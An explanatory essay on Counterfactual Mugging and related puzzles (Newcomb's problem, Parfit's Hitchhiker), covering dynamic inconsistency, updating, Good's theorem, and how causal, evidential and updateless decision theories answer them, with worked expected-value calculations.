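# Counterfactual Mugging, dynamic inconsistency and updateless decision theory

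## The coin-flip case and the terms needed to analyse it

Counterfactual Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Vladimir Nesov posed it in *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009) on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices very reliably and never lies, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. Because the coin came up tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. The agent must decide whether to pay.

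The same payment looks foolish from one point in time and excellent from another. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing back, so it is worth -$100, against $0 for refusing. Just before the toss, an agent that would pay on tails has an even chance of receiving $10,000 and an even chance of losing $100, which comes to

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

An agent that would refuse loses nothing on tails and receives nothing on heads.

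| | Heads | Tails | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Agent that would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This calculation assumes that Omega is never wrong, but paying would still have the higher expected value with a much less accurate predictor. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability r, whether the agent would pay or refuse. The paying agent then expects r × $5,000 − $50 and the refusing agent expects (1 − r) × $5,000, so the paying agent expects more if r exceeds 50.5%. At 90%, the figures are $4,450 and $500. Other versions change the money or the coin. In Martín Soto's 2024 version, the agent is asked for the $100 on heads and the prize is only $1,000, so the expected value of paying, calculated before the toss, falls to $450 with a perfect predictor.

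Nesov's stipulations remove the everyday reasons for paying. Omega will never come back, so the $100 cannot buy better treatment next time, and the payment will change nothing else in the world. One reader responded to the post with a similar story in which a friend named Bob spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, the ticket loses, and Bob asks for his money back. Another reader thought you would really owe Bob the money. A further commenter objected that Bob is a friend, so the $100 is partly an investment in the friendship. The story also doesn't say that Bob would have kept the winnings from someone unwilling to repay him, whereas Omega's offer depends on that link between being willing to pay and receiving the prize.

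On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some world, so an agent might pay for the sake of a twin in a world where the coin showed heads. Nesov also rules out this reason for paying, in a postscript that asks the reader to assume the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of worlds, so that in effect nobody collects the $10,000.

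The agent also learns of the offer and the coin's result at the same time, too late to prepare. With notice, it could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it turned Omega down. After tails, it would then be choosing between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so it would have an ordinary reason to pay. A step that an agent takes now to fix a later choice is called a commitment, and Nesov's agent has made none.

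### Prior, updating and policy

The two valuations differ only in the probabilities that go into them. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities it might yield, weighted by their probabilities. In Counterfactual Mugging, one dollar counts as one unit of utility. Neal (2026) makes the same assumption about a related puzzle in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calling it a convenience because one can always adjust the amounts of money to get the right ratios between utilities.

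An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it takes a given observation into account. For the coin, the prior gives one half to heads and one half to tails, and the $4,950 comes from those numbers. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. Omega asks for money only on tails, so the request settles how the coin landed:

P(heads | Omega asks) = P(heads and Omega asks) / P(Omega asks) = 0 / 0.5 = 0.

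The probability of tails rises to 1, and the $10,000 drops out of the sum because its weight is now zero.

The first set of numbers is the agent's prior only in a hypothetical sense, because Nesov's agent had not heard of the offer before the coin landed. Its prior is the set of probabilities it would have if it left out the result of the toss, and $4,950 is the value it would have given to paying if somebody had asked. Readers of the post saw that the answer then depends on what else the prior contains. They invented a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, being ready to pay is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and being ready to refuse is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only while p is below about 0.33. Another commenter replied that the problem takes Omega's existence as given, and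 that No-mega still almost certainly does not exist once Omega has appeared.

An action is what the agent does on a particular occasion, here handing over the $100 or keeping it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The agent decides only when Omega asks for money, so there are just two policies, "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked". Each involves a single action, which makes it easy to confuse the policy with the action, but their values differ. Once the agent has updated, the action of paying is worth -$100. By the prior, the policy of paying if asked is worth $4,950, because Omega rewards the policy in the heads branch, where the agent never pays. (A branch is one way the uncertain event could turn out.) "Pay if asked" is therefore the prior-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected utility by the prior.

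### Causal and evidential decision theory

The two best-known theories of rational choice both tell an agent to maximise expected utility, and in their standard forms both are updateful: they evaluate actions by probabilities that include everything the agent has observed so far. They disagree about how an action should bear on the probability of the state the world is in. Write U(a, s) for the utility of doing a in state s. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action with the highest value of

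Σₛ P(s | a) × U(a, s),

where P(s | a) is the probability of s conditional on the agent's doing a. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the highest value of

Σₛ Pₐ(s) × U(a, s),

where Pₐ(s) is the probability that s would hold if the agent were to do a. When the action has no influence on s, this is simply P(s). Fusco writes the pair in nearly this form. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives a statistician's version of the contrast. EDT's quantity is the average utility among agents who in fact do a, while CDT's is the average utility there would be if an outside intervention set everybody's action to a.

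Newcomb's problem drives the two apart. The physicist William Newcomb devised it and Robert Nozick brought it into print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take that box alone, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The predictor has filled the boxes and gone. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supposes a predictor that is right 95% of the time and does EDT's sums (in pounds, with the same figures):

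- one box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000
- both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

So EDT recommends taking one box. CDT treats the contents as beyond the agent's influence. If q is the probability that the million is there, one box is worth q × 1,000,000 and both are worth q × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which is more for any q, so CDT recommends taking both. Its defenders hold, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". Those who take one box answer that they are the ones who leave with the million. According to Neal, the debate has gone on for fifty-seven years without a consensus.

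That disagreement between CDT and EDT makes no difference in Counterfactual Mugging once the agent knows the coin landed tails. The agent then gives heads probability 0, and conditioning on paying cannot change that, so EDT assigns paying a value of -$100. CDT assigns the same value because paying cannot cause the coin to have landed heads. Both theories therefore recommend refusing, and LessWrong's page on the case lists "No" as the answer of each. The same page reports general agreement that an agent able to commit to paying in advance should do so. CDT and EDT both recommend committing if the offer comes early enough. CDT stops recommending it once the agent's choice can no longer affect the prediction, while EDT stops only once the agent has learned that the coin landed tails.

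Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may still be unwilling to pay Omega. Taking one box leaves that person with the million, whereas paying Omega always leaves them $100 poorer, and the gain occurs only in a branch that did not happen. For this reason, LessWrong's page describes Newcomb's problem as "all-upside" and Counterfactual Mugging as "mixed-upside".

### Where the case came from

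The idea is a little older than Nesov's post. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about his conversations with Joshua Von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley; Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 30 May. In Von Korff's story, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day, and may give a beggar a penny. A god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny had a beggar been there instead. Von Korff's rule was to plan all future decisions to maximise expected utility as it stands now, then stick to the plan. A traveller who follows this rule gives the penny.

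Easwaran found it very odd to give away a penny in the actual world so that a counterpart who meets a god can have gold, though he granted that it seemed the best overall plan beforehand. In the story, the meetings recur, so a generous traveller will soon collect some gold. Von Korff remarked that if people could get food in no other way, they would notice the generous doing well, and generosity would spread. Nesov's offer is made only once, so someone who pays can't expect to gain from a later one.

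Four months after Nesov's post, LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, listed the problem in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) among those he could not solve. His own theory, timeless decision theory, dealt with Newcomb's problem without any need for commitments. His version of the coin case swaps the two sides and raises the stakes. Omega asks for $1,000 on heads and offers $1,000,000 on tails, so paying is worth $499,500 before the toss. He did not doubt that the agent should pay, since an agent that expected many such offers would modify itself into one that pays. But he admitted that he had no "general theory which replies 'Yes'". By the time Omega asks, the agent knows that it will not get the million. Yudkowsky wanted it to decide as if it did not know, but he had no good formal way of saying how.

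He first credited the problem to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, then added a correction saying that Nesov had invented this formulation independently and that the book contains a related dilemma in which the agent can see into the box with the million. In August 2009 Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with Counterfactual Mugging as its first example. That proposal grew into updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent finds the policy that is best according to its prior, then does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made.

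### Dynamic inconsistency

Before the toss, an agent that follows EDT would say that it should pay on tails, but after tails it refuses. This is called dynamic inconsistency or, by some authors, dynamic instability. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it strictly prefers in advance to respond to an observation with one action, but takes a different action once it makes that observation. CDT shows the same pattern in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent takes both boxes, but Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional Decision Theory* that it would gladly commit to taking one box if the commitment took effect before the prediction.

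Some definitions of dynamic consistency use the plans an agent actually adopts instead of its preferences. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson call an agent dynamically consistent if at each point of choice it carries out the plan it chose at the start. An agent that foresees it will refuse to pay on tails may never adopt the plan to pay, in which case it never breaks a plan. It would still strictly prefer that its later self pay, so it is inconsistent by the preference-based definition. Nesov's agent adopted no plan, so we can only assess its consistency by asking what it would have preferred.

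An agent can change its mind without being dynamically inconsistent. It may correct a calculation error made before the toss, come to care less about money, or learn something new. The last case needs the most care, because the agent in Counterfactual Mugging also changes its answer after learning something. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives the example of a person who thinks on Tuesday that smoking is worth the money and learns on Wednesday that it causes lung cancer. Asked on Tuesday what they should do if they learned that smoking causes cancer, the person would presumably have said "Stop", which agrees with their later choice. The agent in Counterfactual Mugging says in advance that it should pay if the coin lands tails, but after learning only that the coin landed tails, it keeps its money.

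A better-known kind of dynamic inconsistency comes from impatience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes people who prefer a large later reward to a small earlier one while both are far off, but reverse their preference when the small one is close. For example, they plan to save for retirement but spend the money each time they have a chance to save. These people value a reward more as it gets closer. The agent facing Omega values $100 and $10,000 exactly as before, and its preference changes only because the probability it assigns to heads has changed.

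Economists have an axiom for the consistency of plans, which *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) lists separately from the requirement that tastes stay fixed. As *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) states the axiom, an agent that has learned an event E should weakly prefer plan f to plan g if and only if, beforehand, it weakly preferred "f if E happens, g if it does not" to g outright. The two options compared beforehand give the agent the same result if E does not happen. In the coin-flip case, let E be tails, f be paying and g be refusing. The mixed plan would then have to cost $100 on tails and give the agent nothing on heads, as refusing does. Omega does not offer that plan, because a plan to pay on tails also yields $10,000 on heads.

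## When learning preserves an earlier plan and when it overturns it

In most decisions, an agent's plan for one observation doesn't affect what it receives after a different observation. Planning to take an umbrella on grey mornings, for example, doesn't make sunny mornings any better or worse. In such decisions, an agent that waits for the observation, updates on it and picks the action that then looks best will end up following the best advance plan.

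To prove this, list the observations the agent might make, in such a way that it will make exactly one of them and will know which. Write π for a policy and π(o) for the action that the policy assigns to observation o. The policy's value by the prior is then

V(π) = Σₒ P(o) × EU(π(o) | o),

where P(o) is the prior probability of observing o, and EU(a | o) is the expected utility of action a once the agent has updated on o. This formula is correct if two conditions hold:

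1. The policy does not affect how likely each observation is.
2. The payoff in a branch depends only on the action the agent takes in that branch.

If the policy affected the odds, P(o) would vary between policies. If payoffs depended on actions in other branches, the expected utility after o would depend on the whole policy, not just on π(o).

Let π* be the policy of an agent that updates, so that π*(o) is the action with the highest expected utility given o. For any other policy π and every observation o, EU(π*(o) | o) ≥ EU(π(o) | o). Multiplying both sides by P(o) and summing over all observations gives V(π*) ≥ V(π), so the updating agent follows a prior-optimal policy. It also can't have strictly preferred in advance to act differently after some observation, because switching to another action there could not increase that term of the sum and would leave the other terms unchanged.

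For example, suppose somebody has tossed a fair coin to choose between two urns. Urn A holds three red balls and one blue, and urn B holds one red and three blue. The agent draws a ball from the chosen urn, looks at it, and may then bet that the urn is A. The bet wins $100 if the urn is A and loses $120 if it is B. Red and blue are equally likely. After red, the probability of urn A is 3/4, so the bet is worth 0.75 × $100 − 0.25 × $120 = $45. After blue, the probability is 1/4, and the bet is worth 0.25 × $100 − 0.75 × $120 = −$65. There are four policies:

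| Policy | Term for red | Term for blue | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on either colour | +$22.50 | −$32.50 | −$10 |
| Bet only after red | +$22.50 | $0 | $22.50 |
| Bet only after blue | $0 | −$32.50 | −$32.50 |
| Never bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that updates will bet after red and decline after blue, which is the best of the four policies. Before the draw it would have declined the bet, since betting blind loses $10 on average, and after a red ball it accepts. But even before the draw, it would have said that it should accept after a red ball.

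Updating on red deletes the term for blue from the sum and divides the remaining term by the probability of red, which turns $22.50 into $45. Neither step changes which action is best, because the blue term is the same whether the agent bets or declines after red, and dividing by a positive number keeps the actions in the same order. Hanany and Klibanoff call this agreement between advance plans and later choices, known as dynamic consistency, the primary justification for updating by Bayes' rule.

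### When the policy changes what the agent is likely to observe

Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, violates the condition on probabilities. A traveller is stranded in the desert with no cash. A passing driver, who is selfish and a very good judge of character, will give the traveller a lift only if the traveller is going to pay $1,000 on reaching town. Once in town, the traveller is safe and gains nothing by paying.

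Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller and the driver judges correctly 99% of the time. A traveller who would pay reaches town with probability 0.99 and is then $999,000 better off after paying $1,000, so the policy of paying is worth $989,010. A traveller who would refuse reaches town with probability 0.01, so the policy of refusing is worth $10,000. Once in town, however, an agent that has updated on its arrival compares $999,000 for paying with $1,000,000 for refusing, and refuses.

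The payoffs in this case are ordinary, since a traveller left in the desert gets nothing, whatever they would have done in town. The proof fails at the step that multiplies both sides by the same P(o), because the probability of reaching town is 0.01 under the policy of refusing and 0.99 under the other. Refusing is slightly better if the traveller gets to town, but it makes getting there far less likely.

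A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes works the same way. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe a predictor that is right 99% of the time and puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. When an agent sees the million, both CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes to gain another $1,000. These agents seldom find the million, so they expect to win $11,000. If they could commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 whenever the million is present, they would expect to win $990,010, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that agents following either theory would commit if given the chance.

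If the predictor simply forecast which boxes the agent would take, an agent could make every forecast false by taking one box if and only if the million is missing. The predictor avoids this problem by forecasting how the agent would respond to a full box, and each policy then determines the probability that the agent sees the million. Omega makes the same kind of prediction in Counterfactual Mugging, about what the agent would do if the coin landed tails.

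Updating can also lead an agent to pay when the best policy is to refuse. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a wealthy AI system that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict it perfectly. The researcher has a computer virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system hands over $100 million within a day. The researcher releases the virus only when sure that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so a system that updates pays. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus, but would not release it against a system whose policy is to refuse.

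Soares and Fallenstein remark that choosing a policy usually gives the same result as choosing an action after the observation, and that the policy chooser does better whenever the results differ. This must be true if expected value is calculated from the prior. An updating agent's responses to the possible observations make up one of the available policies, so the best policy can't have a lower expected value.

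### When a payoff depends on an action in another branch

In Counterfactual Mugging, the agent's policy has no effect on the odds. The coin is fair, and Omega asks for money on tails whether the agent would pay or refuse. The trouble comes from the payoffs. Let a = 1 if the agent would pay on tails and a = 0 if it would refuse. With a perfect predictor, the value of the policy by the prior is

V(a) = 0.5 × (10,000a) − 0.5 × (100a) = 4,950a.

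The agent does nothing on heads, but its payoff there depends on a, the action it would take on tails. When the agent learns that the coin landed tails, it deletes the heads term and divides the rest by 0.5, which leaves −100a. In the urn example, the deleted term was the same whichever action the agent chose, but here it is 5,000a, the only reason to pay. Updating therefore changes the best choice from a = 1 to a = 0.

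Paying the driver, like taking one box in Newcomb's problem, is correlated with a reward in the same branch, so someone could consistently pay the driver but refuse to pay Omega.

One can instead describe the case so that it violates the condition on probabilities, by dividing heads into two branches, one in which Omega pays out and one in which it does not. Each branch has a fixed payoff, and the agent's policy determines which can occur. The arithmetic and the conflict are the same. Under either description, the case still differs from the Hitchhiker. The traveller's policy changes the chance of reaching town, where the choice is made, whereas an agent that would refuse Omega is just as likely to be asked as one that would pay.

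### How accurate Omega must be

The accuracy that Omega needs depends on the stakes. Suppose again that Omega is right with probability r, whether the agent would pay or refuse. Being willing to pay then raises the chance of the prize on heads from 1 − r to r, a gain of 2r − 1. If Omega asks for c and offers a prize of M, the advantage of paying over refusing, by the prior, is

0.5 × M × (2r − 1) − 0.5 × c.

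This is positive when r exceeds 1/2 + c/(2M), which comes to 50.5% at the usual stakes and 55% with Soto's prize of $1,000.

Soto remarks that any better-than-chance prediction is enough to produce the conflict between the earlier and the later choice. This holds only if the prize can be as large as one likes. If Omega is right 52% of the time, asks for $100 and offers $1,000, the expected advantage of paying is 500 × 0.04 − 50 = −$30, so the agent would prefer to refuse both before and after the toss. For any accuracy r above one half, paying is better by the prior once the prize M exceeds c/(2r − 1), where c is the amount requested. In this example, the prize would have to exceed $2,500.

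Omega's overall accuracy can also be misleading when its errors are lopsided. Suppose 90% of people would pay, and Omega predicts payment for everybody. It is then right 90% of the time, but people who would refuse are as likely to get the prize as people who would pay, so being willing to pay loses $50 on average. Being willing to pay is better on average only if the probability that Omega predicts payment is more than c/M higher for someone who would pay than for someone who would refuse. At the usual stakes, c/M is one percentage point. An agent that has updated on tails refuses however accurate Omega is.

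### Good's theorem and the price of not knowing

Before the toss, an agent that knows it will refuse to pay after seeing tails has a reason not to look at the coin. A well-known theorem appears to rule this out. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was responding to a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse can work out its chance of winning from a little evidence or from a lot, and each figure is correct relative to its evidence. Ayer asked why we should prefer to bet using the figure based on more evidence. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument about series of bets in 1931.

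Good compared deciding now with making a costless observation and then deciding. An agent that decides now has to take one action whatever the observation would have been, so the best it can expect is

maxₐ Σₒ P(o) × EU(a | o).

An agent that looks first can take the best action for each observation, and expects

Σₒ P(o) × maxₐ EU(a | o).

The second figure is at least as high as the first, because the best action after each observation does at least as well as any single action chosen for all of them. The two are equal only if one action is best, or tied for best, after every possible observation. In the urn example, an agent that can't see the ball does best not to bet and expects $0. Seeing the ball raises this to $22.50, so the agent should look if looking is free, and it would pay up to $22.50 to look.

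An agent that doesn't look can follow only policies that prescribe the same action for every observation. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the sound advice behind Good's theorem is to make one's action depend on the answer to a question, in whatever way one likes, when one loses nothing by doing so. One way is to ignore the answer, so the extra options can't leave one worse off. People usually get these options by learning the answer, but a bettor could also program a computer to place bets according to a fact the bettor never learns. Learning doesn't always provide these options, though. An agent that updates on hearing "tails" will refuse to pay Omega, so learning the result removes its option of paying on tails.

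London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, say the theorem requires act-state independence (the agent's actions have no bearing on which state the world is in), dynamic consistency, and a well-behaved prior. A fair coin raises no difficulty about the prior. The agent facing Omega is dynamically inconsistent even though it handles evidence correctly. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that Good's proof needs the agent to be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best action by its new probabilities. His example of an agent that fails this condition is a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst action available. The agent facing Omega meets the condition but violates act-state independence. Omega's prediction is part of the state of the world, and it depends on what the agent would do on tails, which in turn depends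 on whether the agent will have heard the result.

Applying Good's formula anyway shows where the error enters. Take an agent that expects to decide without hearing the result and so to pay, and treat its $10,000 on heads as settled. If it were to look first, it could apparently keep the $10,000 on heads and choose the better of −$100 and $0 on tails, for an expected value of

0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $5,000.

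Looking first appears to be worth $5,000, which is $50 more than the $4,950 the agent expects without looking, as the theorem implies. But a perfect Omega pays nothing on heads to an agent that will refuse on tails, so no agent can collect the $5,000, and looking first is really worth $0.

The same mistake can occur in Newcomb's problem if the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing and the predictor has taken this into account. Skyrms observes that EDT recommends declining to look. An EDT agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, so looking is evidence that the box is empty. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* considers an agent that is convinced it will decline to look and will take one box, and is therefore nearly certain that the million is there. Good's formula then gives looking a value of almost $1,001,000, but an agent that did look would most likely find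 the box empty and leave with $1,000.

Free information can do harm even when no predictor is involved. Finding out who the villain is spoils a crime novel, and Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. In both cases the observation damages the thing the agent was going to use. Hearing "tails" doesn't do this, since the $100 is worth the same as before and the loss occurs only in the heads branch.

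Ahmed and Salow also describe a less obvious case, in which the agent can't tell exactly what it has observed. A clock has a single hand, sixty possible positions and no markings, and a glance narrows the position down only to the true one and its two neighbours. The agent can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is odd, or 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it is even. Before looking, the agent gives each bet a 50% chance of winning, so it buys neither. If the hand is at an odd position, two of the three positions left open by a glance are even. The agent then gives "even" a probability of two thirds, buys that bet and loses. If the hand is at an even position, it buys the bet on "odd" and loses, so it can foresee that looking will cost it 60 cents. Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is, in which case the example could not arise. That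 dispute doesn't affect the case of Omega's coin, because the agent there knows exactly what it has learned.

An agent that will update on news should sometimes pay to avoid hearing it. Suppose Omega tosses the coin, keeps the result hidden, and lets the agent choose whether to hear it before deciding what to do on tails. Omega has predicted that decision, whether or not the agent hears the result first. An EDT agent that hears the result will refuse to pay on tails. With a perfect predictor it then gets nothing on heads either, so hearing the result is worth $0. If the agent stays uninformed, it still gives heads a probability of one half, so it values paying at $4,950 and decides to pay. It should therefore accept any price below $4,950 for not hearing the result first. If Omega is right only 90% of the time, staying uninformed is worth $4,450 and hearing the result is worth $500, so the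 limit falls to $3,950.

Habitually avoiding information would also mean forgoing gains like the $22.50 from seeing the ball, so an agent would have to weigh the benefits of learning against those of coordinating its choices across branches. How much a CDT agent would pay to stay uninformed also depends on when Omega gathers the information behind its prediction. If Omega has already done so, the agent would pay nothing to stay uninformed, because CDT recommends refusing Omega even while the coin is hidden. Paying Omega would cost $50 on average and could no longer affect the prize.

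## When causal and evidential decision theory change their answers

Whether a CDT agent would bind itself to pay also depends on when Omega gathers its information. Suppose someone offers the agent a contract that forces it to pay Omega if the coin lands tails. The Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, describes Omega's prediction as a detailed scan of the agent, taken at a definite time and used in a simulation. The offer could come before the scan, between the scan and the toss, after the toss but before the agent sees the result, or after the agent sees tails. We assume that Omega is a perfect predictor and that an agent without a contract will refuse to pay on tails, as both theories recommend.

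Signing before the scan changes what Omega will find. It brings $10,000 on heads and costs $100 on tails, for an expected value of $4,950, while declining has an expected value of $0. Signing both causes the favourable prediction and is evidence of it, so CDT and EDT give signing the same expected value.

After the scan, nothing the agent does can alter Omega's data. Let q be the probability that the scan showed an agent that would pay. CDT uses the same q whether the agent signs or not:

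- sign: 0.5 × $10,000q − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000q − $50
- decline: 0.5 × $10,000q = $5,000q

Signing is $50 worse for every q, so a CDT agent declines. This is the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, with $50 in place of the $1,000. Under EDT, q can vary with the choice. If signing is conclusive evidence that the scan showed a payer, q is 1 for an agent that signs and 0 for one that declines. Signing is then still worth $4,950.

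The toss changes neither calculation while the result stays hidden, because the agent still gives heads a probability of one half. (The contract must come from somebody other than Omega, whose request for money would reveal the result.) Once the agent sees tails, both theories leave out the prize and count signing as a $100 loss.

| When the offer comes | CDT: value of signing over declining | EDT: value of signing over declining |
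|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | +$4,950, sign | +$4,950, sign |
| After the scan, before the toss | −$50, decline | +$4,950, sign |
| After the toss, result unseen | −$50, decline | +$4,950, sign |
| After seeing tails | −$100, decline | −$100, decline |

A less accurate Omega would lower only the positive figures.

EDT's two middle figures depend on the correlation between signing and the prediction. The Alignment Forum's page calls this assumption questionable but a normal part of the set-up. For example, an agent that had already read Omega's prediction would learn nothing more about it by signing, so EDT would value the contract at −$50 too. All the figures also assume that the agent is sure it is not the simulation inside Omega's prediction.

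### Why CDT's plan can fail before the coin does anything

EDT's probabilities change only when the agent gets new evidence, and the scan provides none. Seeing tails is new evidence, but it doesn't change the correlation between paying and the prediction, so paying is still excellent evidence that Omega predicted payment. However, after tails, the prediction no longer affects how much money the agent gets.

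CDT's probabilities also depend on what the agent can still influence, which can change while its evidence stays the same. Signing affects the prediction before the scan but not after it, so a CDT agent can change its mind about the contract just because an hour has passed.

Changing their answers can cost these agents money. A CDT agent that signed the contract before the scan would pay up to $50 after the scan to get out of it, so it should have asked for a contract with no exit. An EDT agent would pay nothing to get out until it saw tails, and then it would pay up to $100.

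The outcome depends on whether the agent foresees its own reversal. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes naive agents from sophisticated ones. A naive agent plans without allowing for later changes in its preferences. Before the scan, a naive CDT agent would plan to pay but would not sign the contract. It would then get nothing on heads, because Omega would foresee that it was going to drop the plan. A sophisticated agent takes its predicted later choices into account, so it would pay up to $4,950 for the contract.

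Some agents have no opportunity to commit before the predictor scans them. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth. Committing to one box at any later age has no effect on the prediction, so CDT recommends taking both boxes throughout the agent's life. CDT would recommend a one-box policy only if we imagined the agent choosing its own genes before birth. The best advance policy according to CDT therefore depends on how far in advance one asks, so the paper uses EDT's notion of the best advance policy instead.

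Likewise, if Omega predicts from the agent's DNA, a CDT agent will say at every point in its life that it should refuse to pay, and it will refuse. This agent is dynamically consistent by the definition that compares advance preferences with later choices. An EDT agent facing the same Omega is still inconsistent if it regards its choice as correlated with its genes.

### Why choosing a rule is not enough

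Both theories recommend against paying after tails when applied to the act of paying. Having the agent choose a whole decision rule instead, such as "pay if asked", is not enough on its own to change this, and MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs to explain why.

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, which removes the arrows into that variable and leaves its causes unchanged. A mechanised causal graph also gives each variable a mechanism node, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues represent an accurate predictor with an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the prediction's mechanism.

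They work with Newcomb's problem and its transparent version, but one can draw the coin case the same way. Let R be the agent's rule, A its act, C the coin, P the prediction and U the payoff. R influences A and, through the mechanism behind the prediction, P. C influences A, since the agent sees the coin before it acts. U depends on C, A and P. Here are three ways to value paying after the coin has landed tails:

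- choose the act, given tails: E[U | do(A = pay), C = tails] = −$100
- choose the rule, given tails: E[U | do(R = pay if asked), C = tails] = −$100
- choose the rule, ignoring the coin: E[U | do(R = pay if asked)] = $4,950

Here "do" marks an intervention. Refusing is worth $0 in the same three calculations. When the agent chooses the rule given tails, its choice changes Omega's prediction. But the prediction doesn't affect the payoff when the coin lands tails, so the agent still refuses.

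With transparent boxes, the observation blocks the benefit for a different reason. An agent who sees the million has in effect seen the prediction, so no choice of rule can improve the prediction. Given a full box, the rule of taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more than the rule of taking only that one.

Ignoring the coin while still choosing an act doesn't work either. CDT intervenes on the act, which cuts the act's link to the rule, so paying can't affect the prediction and can only lose money. EDT conditions on the act, but Omega asks for money only on tails, so learning that one pays reveals that the coin landed tails. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent must both choose a rule and stop conditioning on its observations if it is to act as it would have wanted to commit itself. For this reason they prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection". In their comparison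 of six theories, the three that condition on observations take both transparent boxes and the other three take only one, regardless of whether a theory measures dependence by evidence, physical causation or logical consequence.

The arrow from R to P in the coin graph also depends on the agent settling its rule before the scan. If the agent revises its rule afterward, Omega never examined the new one. MacDermott and colleagues describe experiments that would show the difference. An outsider can estimate the figures CDT needs by assigning actions to similar agents at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen, and the figures for an updateless version of CDT by assigning decision rules instead. If an experimenter handed out Omega's contracts at random after the scan, signers and non-signers would win the prize equally often, and the signers would end up $50 poorer on average.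 If the experimenter handed them out at random before the scan, the signers would end up $4,950 richer on average.

### Ahmed's cases against CDT

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has argued that CDT gives conflicting advice even when nothing happens between two choices. His book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) describes a case called Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if and only if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. After choosing one box or both, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

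| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss a coin for the boxes, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss a coin for the boxes, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

(Ahmed's case has only the first four plans. The last two belong to a later variant, and their payoffs are averages over the coin.)

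Once the agent has taken its boxes, it is nearly certain that the predictor foresaw its choice, so it bets "right". But whether it took one box or both, it would have received $50 more by making the other choice of boxes and betting "wrong", whichever prediction the predictor made. A CDT agent therefore follows a sequence of choices that it knows to be $50 worse than another it can identify.

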